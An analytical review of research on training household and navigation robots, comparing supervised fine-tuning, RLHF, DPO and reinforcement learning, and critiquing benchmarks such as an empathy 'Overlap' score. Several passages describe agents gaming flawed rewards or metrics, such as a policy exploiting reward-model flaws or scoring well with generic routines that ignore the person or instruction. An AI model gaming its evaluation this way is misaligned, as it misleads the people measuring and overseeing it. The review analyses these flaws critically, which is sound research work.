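Suppose the reference for the lawyer with his new coin is to bring him water, bring him a folder and switch on the radio. A robot that brings water and switches on the radio shares two actions with the reference, so it scores 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.8. A robot that brings him coffee and a book scores 0, even if he would have liked that more, and so does one that brings him coffee and a box for his coins.

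Even a glass of water can score 0 on Overlap, because the list has one command for a mug of water and another for a glass of water from the bathroom, and Overlap counts them as completely different actions. It also counts putting the same mug on the bedroom table and on the kitchen table as different actions, and it doesn't include the robot's words.

The Overlap measure strongly favours instruction fine-tuning. The same model wrote both the training examples and the reference answers, and GPT-4o selected both. Fine-tuning makes responses like these more probable, so it should raise Overlap. RLHF doesn't train the policy to stay close to them, and if it led the policy to a good response unlike the reference answers, Overlap would fall.

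The test scenes may also be very similar to the training scenes. Each combination of a character and a movement sequence appears in five scenes. If Chen and colleagues divided the scenes at random, nearly every test scene has the same character and movements as at least one training scene. A model could do well partly by remembering which objects usually go with the lawyer. This would help the fine-tuned copy more, because it had seen the preferred responses themselves.

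A robot could get a respectable Overlap score while ignoring the person. Suppose it always brings water and switches on the radio. Measured against the five preferred responses in the labelling examples, it would score 0.8 for the lawyer, 0.5 each for the nurse, the artist and the librarian, and 0 for the travel blogger. This averages 0.46, or 46 on the scale in the table, compared with GPT-4-turbo's 40 on the test scenes. Five examples are far too few to predict its score on the real test, but Chen and colleagues don't report a baseline of this kind, so it is unclear how much of the fine-tuned copy's 55.87 comes from adapting to different people.

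The references also depend on information that the agents didn't have. The language model that wrote them was given a description of the situation, such as the librarian being too anxious to call back a publisher interested in her stories. The agents observed only that she ran to her phone, put it down, picked up an apple and wondered aloud whether to call. An agent that can't work out what is going on will get the highest Overlap by doing whatever the references usually do, which it can learn very well by copying thousands of examples.

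Other benchmarks avoid these problems by checking the outcome. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tests an agent on ADAPT, a benchmark of household cooking tasks in which each simulated user has hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. The score is the fraction of preferences satisfied at the end. If the lawyer's preferences were to have something to drink and somewhere to keep his coins, the robot that brought coffee and a box would get full marks. However, somebody has to decide what the preferences are, which is harder when a person sighs than when they order breakfast.

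### How little the RLHF copy trained

Chen and colleagues plausibly attribute the low RLHF score to an undertrained reward model. They trained it with only about 70 updates on 9,000 pairs, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had about 65,000 comparisons for their summaries. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the reward model agreed with GPT-4o on pairs it hadn't trained on, which would help check this explanation.

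The policy itself also trained very little under PPO. Fine-tuning made about 64 times as many updates, at a much higher learning rate. Both runs used versions of Adam, an optimisation algorithm that normally changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. PPO's 70 updates at a learning rate of 0.0000001 could therefore move a weight by about 0.000007, while fine-tuning could move one by about 0.7, even allowing for its steadily falling learning rate. These are rough upper limits, since weights don't move in the same direction at every step, but they differ by a factor of about 100,000.

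RLHF raised Overlap from 0.73 to 23.75, which is surprising given such small adjustments. One possible reason is that the models always gave their most probable answer in the tests. If an agent was almost equally likely to do nothing and to fetch water, a tiny change in the probabilities could switch its answer. But this would explain the increase only if the probabilities were that close in a large share of the scenes.

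PPO may also have started from a model that had already done some supervised training. Chen and colleagues describe no such stage, but they cite the InstructGPT paper as the source of their method, and InstructGPT had one. But if PPO started from the fine-tuned copy, it must have cut Overlap from 55.87 to 23.75, which is just as hard to explain with such small adjustments. The learning rate in the paper could also be a misprint.

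If PPO did start from the original model, it would have had the exploration problem, because the policy hardly ever produced a usable action for the reward model to score. The sampling settings would have made this worse. The policy chose each token only from the most likely options that together made up 80% of the probability. If it had a 90% chance of doing nothing in some scene and a 1% chance of fetching something, it would never have tried fetching anything during training.

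The reward model would also have been poorly prepared for the responses it had to score. It was trained on pairs in which both responses came from a capable model choosing from the list of commands. A typical pair was something like "water, folder and radio" against "water and radio". Such comparisons don't show how bad it is to do nothing or to write a command that doesn't exist. Those were the original model's main faults, so the reward model had to score them without relevant training data. Fine-tuning didn't have this problem because all its examples showed the right format.

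Training for longer wouldn't necessarily have made the robot more considerate, because the KL penalty is very weak with β at 0.01. If two responses start out equally likely and one scores just 0.1 higher, that one is about 22,000 times as probable at the optimum. Any flaw in the reward model would therefore eventually dominate the policy's behaviour.

For example, if the reward model had learned to score more actions as kinder, a well-trained policy might respond to every sigh by bringing water, coffee, a book and a pillow and turning on the radio and the TV. If the reference was to bring water and a book, this robot's Overlap would be 2 × 2 ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.5. A robot that brought only the water would score 0.67. A low average Overlap could therefore come from an agent that does too little, does far too much, or makes sensible choices that differ from the reference. Chen and colleagues write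 that the RLHF copy took empathetic actions and used more empathetic language, and they give a few examples, but they don't report how many actions it took or how often it took none.

### An empathy scale without scores for the trained models

Chen and colleagues also designed an evaluation that doesn't use reference answers. They adapted it from the RoPE scale, a questionnaire that Charrier and colleagues published in 2019 to measure how empathetic a robot seems to the person dealing with it. People say how much they agree with statements such as "The robot comforts me when I am upset." Some statements are about whether the robot understands the person, and others are about how it responds. Agreeing with some statements counts against the robot, such as the statement that its response is too fixed and automatic for the person to get through to it.

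In the adapted version, no person deals with the robot. GPT-4-turbo reads a description of the scene and the robot's response, then gives a score out of 10 for each of seven qualities:

- whether the response relates to what the person did and said
- whether it takes account of the person's character and background
- whether the robot recognises emotions and expresses suitable ones
- whether it helps the person with their emotions
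- whether it is useful
- whether it adapts to different people and situations
- whether its words and actions are consistent

A script checks an eighth quality, legality, or whether the actions are on the permitted list. On 50 samples, human ratings of the first seven qualities agreed fairly well with GPT-4-turbo's (the average intraclass correlation was about 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement).

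This would have compared the two training methods much more fairly. A robot that brought the lawyer coffee and a box could get a high score, and the separate legality score would show whether training had made the agent better or worse at producing valid commands. But Chen and colleagues published these scores only for GPT-4o and an open model called LLaVA, not for either trained copy of Llama. Their experiment therefore provides no direct evidence on whether preference training makes an agent more socially appropriate, or whether it makes the agent less competent in the process.

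The published scores are another reason not to read too much into Overlap. In the tests with video, LLaVA's Overlap was 38% lower than GPT-4o's (17.19 against 27.60), but its average rating for empathetic actions was only 8% lower (6.87 against 7.43). With text descriptions in place of video, GPT-4o's Overlap was 24.39, almost the same as the RLHF copy's 23.75. This doesn't show that the RLHF copy would have earned GPT-4o's ratings, but a judge can evidently rate responses as fairly empathetic even when their Overlap is in the twenties.

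GPT-4o had almost no trouble writing valid commands, scoring 9.97 out of 10 for legality. Its lowest scores were for taking account of the individual (5.69) and adapting to the situation (6.19), so for a capable model, the hard part of this benchmark was fitting the response to the person. An agent's Overlap doesn't separate that skill from the much easier one of writing valid commands, where the untrained Llama failed.

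The instructions for scoring adaptability also conflict with the labelling examples. They list frequently getting a glass of water or turning on the radio as examples of rigid behaviour, but four of the five preferred responses in the labelling examples include water or the radio. GPT-4-turbo could therefore mark down a robot for habits learned from GPT-4o's labels.

### The comparison with GPT-4-turbo

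Besides comparing the fine-tuned copy's responses with a reference, Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4o and a group of human annotators pairs of responses, one from the fine-tuned copy and one from GPT-4-turbo, and asked which was more empathetic. GPT-4o and the annotators both chose the fine-tuned copy's response more often.

GPT-4o was far from a neutral judge. Its prompt contained the same five examples that Chen and colleagues had used to label the training data. The fine-tuned copy had learned from 9,000 responses that GPT-4o selected with the help of those examples, while GPT-4-turbo had only the instructions and a couple of sample answers. It isn't surprising, then, that GPT-4o preferred the fine-tuned copy. If GPT-4o tended to favor extra actions and drinks, the copy would have learned to include them in training and been rated higher for them in testing.

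The human comparison is better evidence, because the annotators could disagree with GPT-4o, but it used only 10 annotators and 10 pairs of responses. Having 10 annotators makes the verdict on each pair more reliable, but it doesn't make up for having so few pairs. If the two models were equally likely to win each pair, there would still be a 38% chance that the fine-tuned copy won at least six of the ten.

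This comparison also can't show whether copying is better than preference training, because it didn't include the RLHF version of the agent. Chen and colleagues could have tested this directly, though on a small scale, by asking the same ten people to choose between the fine-tuned and RLHF versions.

### Copying as a first step

The experiment does show that a fairly small amount of imitation can turn a model that hardly acts into one that acts readily. After Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for one pass on 9,000 machine-written examples, without human demonstrations, it went from doing nothing in most scenes to choosing actions that were often on the reference list. This fits Kim and colleagues' household benchmark, where fine-tuning improved the execution of commands much more than the choice of socially appropriate ones.

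The experiment also gives some support to the usual practice of fine-tuning before RLHF. If PPO did start from the original model, then Chen and colleagues used it to teach the command format and good social judgement at the same time. That is a bad way to teach a format, because the reward model had learned only about fine differences between valid responses. A developer who has to choose one method for a model that hasn't yet learned the format should probably choose fine-tuning.

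To find out whether preference training adds anything after fine-tuning, somebody would have to start PPO from the fine-tuned copy and compare the result with that copy. People who didn't know which model was which could judge the responses, and a script could count the invalid commands. The experiment would be fairly easy because the data are public and an 8-billion-parameter model is cheap to train.

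## Does training on feedback keep an agent able to do its tasks?

Training on feedback usually keeps an agent able to do its tasks, and in simulated homes it has often made agents more competent. But in all of the experiments below, people or programs rewarded the agent for getting the job done. The experiments show that reinforcement learning needn't damage an agent's skills, but they don't test whether rewarding considerate behaviour would.

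### Marking progress in a virtual playhouse

The best evidence with human judges is four years old. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents in the Playhouse, a simulated house full of toys and furniture. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, carries out the instructions and can reply in a chat. The researchers recorded people in both roles, then trained an agent by behavioural cloning to play the solver. They built the agent without a large pretrained language model, and it had 71 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

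Behavioural cloning came before training on feedback because agents that skip it move at random and talk nonsense, according to DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022).

People then gave the cloned agent instructions, and raters watched recordings of the results. In ordinary RLHF, the raters would have chosen the better of two episodes. This works for two summaries of the same post, but five-minute episodes in the Playhouse are hard to compare because they can involve different rooms, objects and requests. One agent might stack blocks while another answers a question about a duck. Starting both episodes in the same room helps only briefly, because they soon diverge.

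The raters instead judged moments within a single episode. They clicked whenever the agent made progress towards the setter's goal or moved away from it. They made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode.

Abramson and colleagues turned these marks into a reward with what they call an inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model. A network gives a score U, the utility, to everything that has happened up to a given moment. If there are only positive marks between two moments, the later moment counts as preferred, and if there are only negative marks, the earlier one does. Training ignores pairs with both kinds of mark between them. It fits U to the preferences with the usual Bradley-Terry formula, comparing two moments instead of two responses.

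The agent's reward at each step is the change in U, so it gets credit or blame at the step that caused the change. Suppose the setter asks for a glass of water when U is 0. U rises to 1 when the agent picks up the glass and to 1.5 when it reaches the sofa, then falls back to 0 when it drops the glass. The rewards are +1, +0.5 and −1.5, which sum to 0.

For the reinforcement stage, the simulator recreated recorded episodes and replayed the setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely. The replayed setter couldn't react to the agent or answer its questions. This matters little when the task is to put a duck on a shelf, but a robot that practises with a recording can't learn how people respond to its actions, such as when the woman on the sofa waves the glass away.

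### What the feedback improved

When people gave live instructions to the agent trained on feedback, it succeeded 89% of the time, about 93% of people's success rate in the same role. It succeeded significantly more often than the agent trained only by cloning, and it finished sooner.

On a scripted test called "Position", where the agent has to put one object next to another, the cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 updates. Adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled its success rate. The agent with reinforcement learning also beat a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters on all six scripted tests.

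A second round of feedback helped further. When people asked for towers of various objects, the cloned agent succeeded 28% of the time, rising to 57% after one round of feedback. The researchers then collected new judgements of the improved agent and trained again, and it reached 72%, compared with 61% for human players. Abramson and colleagues describe a learned reward as local: its scores are useful only for behaviour close to what the raters have seen, so a better agent needs new ratings.

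An agent trained on hand-written rewards for the six scripted tests did well on those tests but badly on 162 scenarios taken from episodes in which people had tried to challenge an agent. People in the Playhouse asked for things that no programmer had anticipated, so human judgement was useful even for ordinary chores.

### Progress is not manners

Raters were told to judge the agent almost entirely on progress. They gave a positive mark when it completed an instruction or came closer to doing so, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. These criteria overlap slightly with good behaviour, since knocking things over counted against the agent and asking a relevant question counted in its favour. But an agent would have earned full marks for fetching the duck even if it barged between two people to get it. Waiting for somebody to finish a phone call would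 have earned it nothing, and a strict rater might have marked it down.

The final evaluation had the same limits, because the setters reported only whether each interaction had succeeded. The Playhouse study is therefore good evidence that human feedback can improve competence, but only indirect evidence about social behaviour. It shows that people can give usable judgements of an embodied agent in the middle of a task, and a developer would also need such judgements to train the agent to treat people well.

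Cloning also continued throughout the reinforcement stage. The agent trained on a weighted sum of the cloning and reinforcement losses, so the human demonstrations kept pulling it back towards ordinary human behaviour. The comparison with an agent that only continued cloning is a fair test of what feedback adds, but it doesn't show that the agent would have stayed competent on feedback alone.

The gains were smaller for answering questions than for moving around, possibly because of how the losses were weighted. For language, the cloning loss had a weight of 5 and the reinforcement loss a weight of 0.1. For movement, the weights were 1 and 0.5. These weights don't measure influence directly because the two losses are on different scales, but the researchers clearly let feedback change the agent's movements more freely than its speech.

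### Preferences between household plans

More recent work on planning mostly does not use human raters. *World Modeling Makes a Better Planner* (Wang, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised and preference training on chores in a simulated home, such as putting a chilled apple on the dinner table. Its method, D²PO (dual preference optimisation), uses DPO to train the model to prefer better actions and, at the same time, correct descriptions of what the home will be like after an action.

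To collect the preferences, a program had a model propose several actions at each step. The feedback on each action came from GPT-4o, which scored how much it would help, and from a rule in the simulator, which checked whether it was possible. The two scores counted equally. The program followed the promising branches until one reached the goal, then paired each action on that path with the alternatives at the same step.

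All the models started with supervised training on 4,500 examples. Some then trained on 15,000 preference pairs, either with ordinary DPO on actions alone or with D²PO. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed. In the bracketed scores, plans longer than an expert's get less credit, so a plan twice as long gets half the credit.

| Model and scenes | Supervised only | Then DPO | Then D²PO |
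|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B, familiar | 44.6 (40.3) | 53.9 (49.4) | 58.1 (53.3) |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, new | 50.8 (46.7) | 57.6 (53.7) | 61.5 (57.2) |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, familiar | 41.4 (37.6) | 49.5 (44.4) | 54.8 (50.2) |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, new | 48.1 (44.3) | 58.8 (51.2) | 61.6 (55.8) |
| Llama 3.2 11B, familiar | 43.0 (35.3) | 46.1 (39.7) | 51.2 (44.8) |
| Llama 3.2 11B, new | 50.3 (46.0) | 52.3 (47.4) | 57.6 (52.3) |

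Preference training improved every overall score in both familiar and new scenes. In familiar scenes, it reduced Qwen's ordering errors, such as trying to put down an object before picking it up, from 212 to 141.

The score in brackets overstates the gain in efficiency because it also rises when a model succeeds more often. Dividing it by the success rate gives the average credit per completed task. This rose only from 90% to 92% for Qwen in familiar scenes, and from 82% to 88% for Llama.

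Ordinary DPO also made some skills worse. LLaVA's success at heating things in familiar scenes fell from 50.5% to 44.9%, even though its overall score rose by eight points.

Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute the improvement to learning from mistakes as well as successes, but the preference-trained models also had more data and more training. D²PO still did better when the researchers enlarged both datasets, but it had the extra preference pairs in every comparison. The models were also small ones from 2024, and GPT-6 Astra's results on LUDIUS suggest that the newest models need much less help with such chores.

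In *Structured Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Long-Horizon Task Planning*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had a model, rather than people, judge its own reasoning for relevance, consistency and attention to what it could see. Its success rate was 4.7 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method in VirtualHome, the simulator Chen and colleagues used for their empathetic agent, and 2.1 points higher in another simulator. An AI judge can therefore help with planning in VirtualHome, so Chen and colleagues' poor RLHF result is less likely to reflect a general weakness of preference training there.

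In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*, Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) ranked plans by how often a second agent could carry them out, then trained the planner on those rankings with DPO. They noticed that an agent can score well by using generic routines that serve many goals while ignoring the instruction, so their test fails an agent that achieves anything beyond the instruction. A similar rule for empathetic robots would fail one that brings everybody water, coffee and a book regardless of what each person needs.

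### When the situation changes

A household robot will encounter objects, rooms and requests that were not in its training. Reinforcement learning had a clear advantage in unfamiliar situations in several experiments, all of which used rewards that a program could check.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, tested this on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and place it on a plate. One copy of the model learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion-planning program, the point at which adding more stopped helping. Another started with 140 demonstrations and then trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward was 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it on the plate.

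| Test condition | Supervised success (%) | PPO success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| Heavy visual noise | 50.5 | 66.7 |
| New objects | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| New wording of the instruction | 67.2 | 89.1 |
| New starting position of the arm | 33.9 | 79.7 |
| Object moved during the task | 28.6 | 74.5 |

PPO was about 16 points ahead of supervised fine-tuning under familiar conditions, and its lead was no larger under visual noise. It was 46 points ahead when the arm started in an unusual position or somebody moved the object. The supervised robot often carried on without adjusting, while the PPO robot had learned to recover from failed grasps. This may be partly because the motion planner's demonstrations didn't include such mishaps. Human demonstrations might include more recoveries and narrow the gap.

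PPO also beat GRPO and DPO in these experiments. Liu and colleagues had to construct DPO's preferences from the same sparse reward, and they suspect this gave DPO too little information about which attempts were better. The large numbers in the table therefore show the value of practice with a checkable goal, and they don't apply to preference training in general.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found an even starker contrast in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained a model to follow directions through city streets using compass headings, then tested it with "left" and "right" instead. In a version with text descriptions of the streets, the starting model chose the correct action 80.8% of the time when tested with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning on compass headings raised this to 91.8%, and further supervised training on them lowered it to 1.3%. On a card game with changed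 values for the face cards, the starting model solved 11.5% of problems, the reinforcement-trained model 15.0% and the supervised one 3.4%.

A fall to 1.3% probably doesn't mean that the model lost what it had learned about streets. It would also fail at almost every step if it kept answering "north" when the only valid answers were "left" and "right". That would still be a serious loss of competence in a household robot, which might stop working whenever the manufacturer changed its list of commands.

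The claim in the paper's title needs some qualification. In the card game, the benefit depended on letting the model revise its answers after a program had checked them. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new rule by 6.0 points with up to ten checks per problem, but by only 0.5 points with one. When Chu and colleagues skipped supervised training, every attempt at reinforcement learning on the card game failed because the model gave rambling answers that the program couldn't score. Chen and colleagues' RLHF copy may have had the same problem. Reinforcement learning also couldn't repair a model that had already overfitted to one rule through too much supervised training.

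Better examples might close some of the gap between supervised training and reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes much of the difference to the training data and proposes filtering the examples used for supervised training. This would suit robots, because practice is expensive. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the main trade-off as one between robustness and the cost of practice. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model with Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that reinforcement learning could be extremely unstable on large robot models, so they alternated it with supervised training to stabilize it. Supervised training played a similar role for DeepMind's agents.

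### Losing old skills

Training an agent on a new skill can make it lose an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a robot that learns to comfort people might no longer be able to open the fridge.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on mathematics, science questions, software tool use and a simulated robot arm. After the arm learned to pick up a can, the researchers tested whether it could still open and close drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare those that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left the old skills almost unchanged, while supervised training consistently eroded them, most sharply in mathematics. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no explicit KL penalty.

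The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's behaviour on the new task had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. A small experiment shows why supervised training and reinforcement learning differ. A network was shown a handwritten digit and had to name any digit that was odd or even to match, so "2" was a correct answer to a picture of a 4. Supervised training taught it one arbitrary set of correct answers, while reinforcement learning accepted any correct answer, so the network could keep the ones it already tended to give. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in the language models.

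The same thing could happen with a household robot. Suppose it responds to a sigh by bringing tea 60% of the time, dusting 30% and bringing water 10%, and that either drink would be fine. If every training example shows water, a robot that copies them perfectly has a KL divergence of 2.3 from its starting behaviour. If training rewards either drink instead, the robot can change much less and still always bring a drink. The closest such policy to its starting behaviour brings tea 86% of the time and water 14%, with a divergence of 0.36.

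Supervised training doesn't always cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. When Shenfeld and colleagues used the correct answers closest to the network's original behaviour as examples, supervised training caused even less forgetting. Training on examples generated by a reinforcement-trained model worked as well as reinforcement learning itself. A developer could therefore reduce forgetting by choosing examples that the robot could plausibly have produced.

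Preference training doesn't automatically protect old skills either. The researchers also tested SimPO, a relative of DPO, on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers that the model hadn't generated itself. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised training. DPO on pairs generated by the robot itself might cause less, but the researchers didn't test this.

How much a robot forgets also depends on the model and on how developers train it. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (2026) describes severe forgetting when vision-language-action models learn new tasks from examples, and proposes reinforcement learning with computed rewards instead. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) concludes that these models forget less than expected. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) may help explain the difference. It found that combining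 a pretrained model, practice on the model's own behaviour and LoRA kept forgetting low, and that removing any one of the three made forgetting significantly worse.

All of this evidence on forgetting comes from checkable or computed rewards, and there is reason to expect that a reward model trained on human preferences would protect less against it. Once a robot always succeeds, training on a reward of 1 or 0 stops changing its behaviour, whereas training on a preference score usually continues to change it. With a KL penalty as weak as Chen and colleagues', even a 55% preference for water over tea would lead the robot to bring water almost every time. It would then have moved as far from its original behaviour as if it had copied examples that showed only water.

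## Can a robot move more considerately without failing more often?

It can, at least when a hand-written rule defines what counts as considerate. In the clearest test, reinforcement learning taught a simulated robot dog to keep off roads and lawns more consistently. The robot took slightly longer routes but reached its destination about as often as before. Results are more mixed when the reward comes from people's preferences. One robot trained that way hit fewer pedestrians but ran out of time on almost a third of its trips.

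Navigation suits this question because researchers can measure how considerately and how competently a robot moves on the same trip. A record of the robot's position shows whether it arrived, how far it travelled and whether it entered areas it should have avoided.

### Keeping off the grass

In *SocialNav*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model that predicts the next five points of a path from recent camera images and the coordinates of a destination. The model learned first by imitation, from 2 million routes reconstructed from internet videos, 1.7 million simulated routes and 340,000 routes recorded by real robots. It also trained on social-reasoning data, including 1.2 million images in which people had outlined where walking is acceptable and 825,000 explanations of navigation decisions written by a larger AI model.

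The researchers then added reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same situation. Nobody judged these attempts. A formula computed the reward, so the experiment tests reinforcement learning after imitation, without any human feedback. The main part of the reward was:

reward = 2 × σ((robot's clearance − expert's clearance) / 0.5)

Clearance is the average distance from the path to the nearest place where the robot shouldn't go, such as a road, a flower bed or a wall. The expert is a planning program that follows the walkways. A path with the same clearance as the expert's earns a reward of 1.0. If distances are in metres, half a metre more earns 1.46 and half a metre less earns 0.54. The robot also earns smaller rewards for staying near the expert's path, moving smoothly and making progress.

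None of these terms measures the distance to people. The map marks lawns and roads but not pedestrians, so the clearance reward is the same whether the robot gives somebody plenty of room on the pavement or brushes past them.

### What reinforcement learning added

The test used nine real places that the researchers had scanned into a simulator: three parks, three streets, two offices and a campus. The robot made 20 trips in each, among simulated pedestrians who didn't make way for it. A trip succeeded if the robot got within three metres of its destination with no more than two collisions.

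Distance compliance is the share of the robot's path that is on acceptable ground. Success weighted by path length (SPL) is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the robot's path. A failed trip scores zero on both. If the shortest path is 100 metres and the robot walks 110 metres to reach its destination, 99 of them on the pavement, it scores 90% for compliance and 91% for SPL.

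The last two columns below show how the robot behaved on the trips it completed. They are compliance and SPL divided by the success rate, and Guo and colleagues don't report them.

| Training | Success (%) | Compliance (%) | SPL (%) | Compliance, successful trips (%) | SPL, successful trips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation without social-reasoning data | 82.2 | 69.8 | 77.8 | 84.9 | 94.6 |
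| The same, then reinforcement learning | 80.0 | 68.1 | 78.9 | 85.1 | 98.6 |
| Imitation with social-reasoning data | 84.4 | 78.2 | 79.4 | 92.7 | 94.1 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 86.1 | 82.5 | 77.4 | 95.8 | 89.9 |
| The same, but with no clearance reward | 84.7 | 61.4 | 78.5 | 72.5 | 92.7 |

The changes in success are small. The first four success rates correspond to whole numbers of trips out of 180, which suggests that each model made each trip once. If so, reinforcement learning raised the number of successful trips from 152 to 155 with the social-reasoning data and lowered it from 148 to 144 without that data. With 180 trips, the standard error of a success rate near 85% is about 2.7 points, so either change could easily be due to chance. The results support the conclusion that the robot didn't start failing much more often, but not that it became more competent.

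The robot did move more considerately when it had the social-reasoning data. On successful trips, the share of the distance it travelled on acceptable ground rose from 92.7% to 95.8%. Over 100 metres, that is about four metres off acceptable ground instead of seven.

Without the social-reasoning data, overall compliance fell from 69.8% to 68.1%. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning makes a model behave worse if it lacks social knowledge. But compliance on successful trips hardly changed, although the directness of the routes did. The fall came from the four extra failures, each of which counts as zero. Their broader point still holds, because reinforcement learning improved behaviour only in the model that had already learned what acceptable ground looks like.

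Adding the social-reasoning data to the imitation stage raised compliance on successful trips by 7.8 points, more than the 3.1 points gained from the reinforcement learning that followed.

The last row of the table shows what happened when the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning with the weight of the clearance reward set to zero and everything else unchanged. Success stayed at about 85%, but compliance on successful trips fell to 72.5%, far below its level after imitation. Training without the clearance reward had undone much of the considerate behavior the robot learned from examples. One of the remaining reward terms may have made this worse by encouraging the robot to cut corners, because it rewards the robot for ending up further from its starting point, in a straight line, than the expert did.

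The same could happen to a household robot. If developers fine-tune it on considerate examples and then train it only to finish chores quickly, it might still do the chores well but stop waiting for people to finish their phone calls. A test that measures only task success would not detect this change.

The researchers also tried the finished model on a real robot dog, which completed 51 of 60 trips at a street crossing, an office park and a shopping mall. They didn't test the imitation-only version or report compliance in these trials. *ABot-N0* (2026), a later model trained with the same reinforcement learning method, reached 88.3% success and 85.1% compliance in the simulator. Its compliance on successful trips was therefore about 96%, nearly the same as its predecessor's.

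### Is a longer route a cost?

With the social-reasoning data, reinforcement learning lowered SPL on successful trips from 94.1% to 89.9%. The average route went from roughly 6% to roughly 11% longer than the shortest path. Guo and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, since keeping to walkways is often less direct.

Whether the lower SPL counts as a loss depends on how the shortest path is defined. If that path crosses a lawn, a robot that walks around the lawn is doing what its developers wanted, but its SPL still falls. If the shortest path already follows the walkways, the extra distance is a real detour. The definition in *SocialNav* doesn't specify which kind of path it uses. There is some reason to suspect a real detour, because the clearance reward keeps rising after the robot has matched the clearance of the expert, who already keeps a safe distance from everything. A robot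 could therefore earn more reward by taking a wider path than anyone needs.

SPL is even harder to interpret when people are moving around. *FLUX* (2026), which trains navigation policies for several kinds of robot, notes that the shortest path is often unsafe in these conditions. It therefore also reports the average length of successful trips, without comparing it to an ideal length.

Some developers decide in advance how much courtesy counts. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a robotics competition, ranks robots by a weighted sum of success (0.4), path efficiency, measured by SPL (0.3), and the share of time spent at least half a metre from everybody (0.3). A point of path efficiency therefore counts as much as a point of personal space. A robot that stood still in an empty corner would score 30 out of 100 for distance alone.

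*RLSLM* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule-based reward that weighs people's discomfort against the length of the agent's route. The simulated agent loses 1 point for every 45-centimetre step, plus a penalty for making people uncomfortable. Psychologists had fitted the formula for this penalty to experiments on human behaviour. The penalty grows quickly as the agent gets closer, and it is roughly 40% larger directly in front of a person than directly behind. When the agent and a person face each other half a metre apart, it works out at about 0.46 points per step. The agent would therefore add one step to its route to avoid slightly more than two steps at that distance.

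Thirty students and university staff stood still in virtual reality while the agent walked past them, and rated their comfort at an average of 4.21 out of 5. The better of two older rule-based planners scored 1.12 points lower. This suggests that a hand-written reward can produce behaviour that people find comfortable if its numbers come from studying people. Kou and colleagues didn't compare their agent with one trained by imitation, so the ratings don't show which training method is better.

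### People and pavements

*SocialNav*'s compliance measure would be almost useless in a living room, because its annotation rules treat all obstacle-free indoor floor as acceptable ground. A robot bringing water to the tired woman on the sofa would get a perfect score even if it squeezed between her and someone she was talking to.

Measures based on distance to people are better suited to a home, but they are also incomplete. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) asked people how comfortable they felt walking near a robot. The smallest distance between them affected comfort, but it was not the most important factor. Smoothness of movement also mattered, and some people disliked the robot's speed.

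*Look Further* (2026) tested a delivery robot in a residential building. When the robot approached people head-on, they had a better impression of it if it detected them from further away and moved aside earlier. They didn't reach their destinations any faster, so measuring their walking time would have missed the benefit. At intersections, where the robot couldn't detect people until late, the same system made no significant difference to their impressions.

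Researchers haven't settled on a standard set of measures for how robots move around people. *RESONATE* (2026), which tests service robots in the real world, calls the choice of measures an open problem and uses six social measures and four for navigation. Without a standard set, studies are hard to compare, because a robot that is polite by one measure may be only average by another.

### Scoring written advice

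Two studies compare supervised training with preference or reinforcement training on a simpler task. The model receives an image from a robot's point of view and writes what the robot should do, such as "turn slightly right". Both studies use the same 325 images, 60 of them for testing.

For *SocialNav-MoE*, Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao (2025) trained a small model on human-annotated answers, then used reinforcement learning, then did more supervised training. The reward was a computed measure of how similar the model's text was to the annotated answer. On that measure, the model scored 0.506 with reinforcement learning and 0.476 without it. Reinforcement learning also improved its scores on two other measures of text similarity. A version trained with DPO scored 0.472, slightly worse than the version with neither DPO nor reinforcement learning.

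These gains are weak evidence of better manners. Reinforcement learning had an advantage on one of the test measures because that measure was also its reward. Similarity of wording is also a crude guide to what a robot should do. "Turn slightly left" and "turn slightly right" probably score as very similar, though one of them might send the robot into somebody's path. When Kawabata and colleagues trained and tested the model on single questions instead of conversations, reinforcement learning raised the score only from 0.460 to 0.463.

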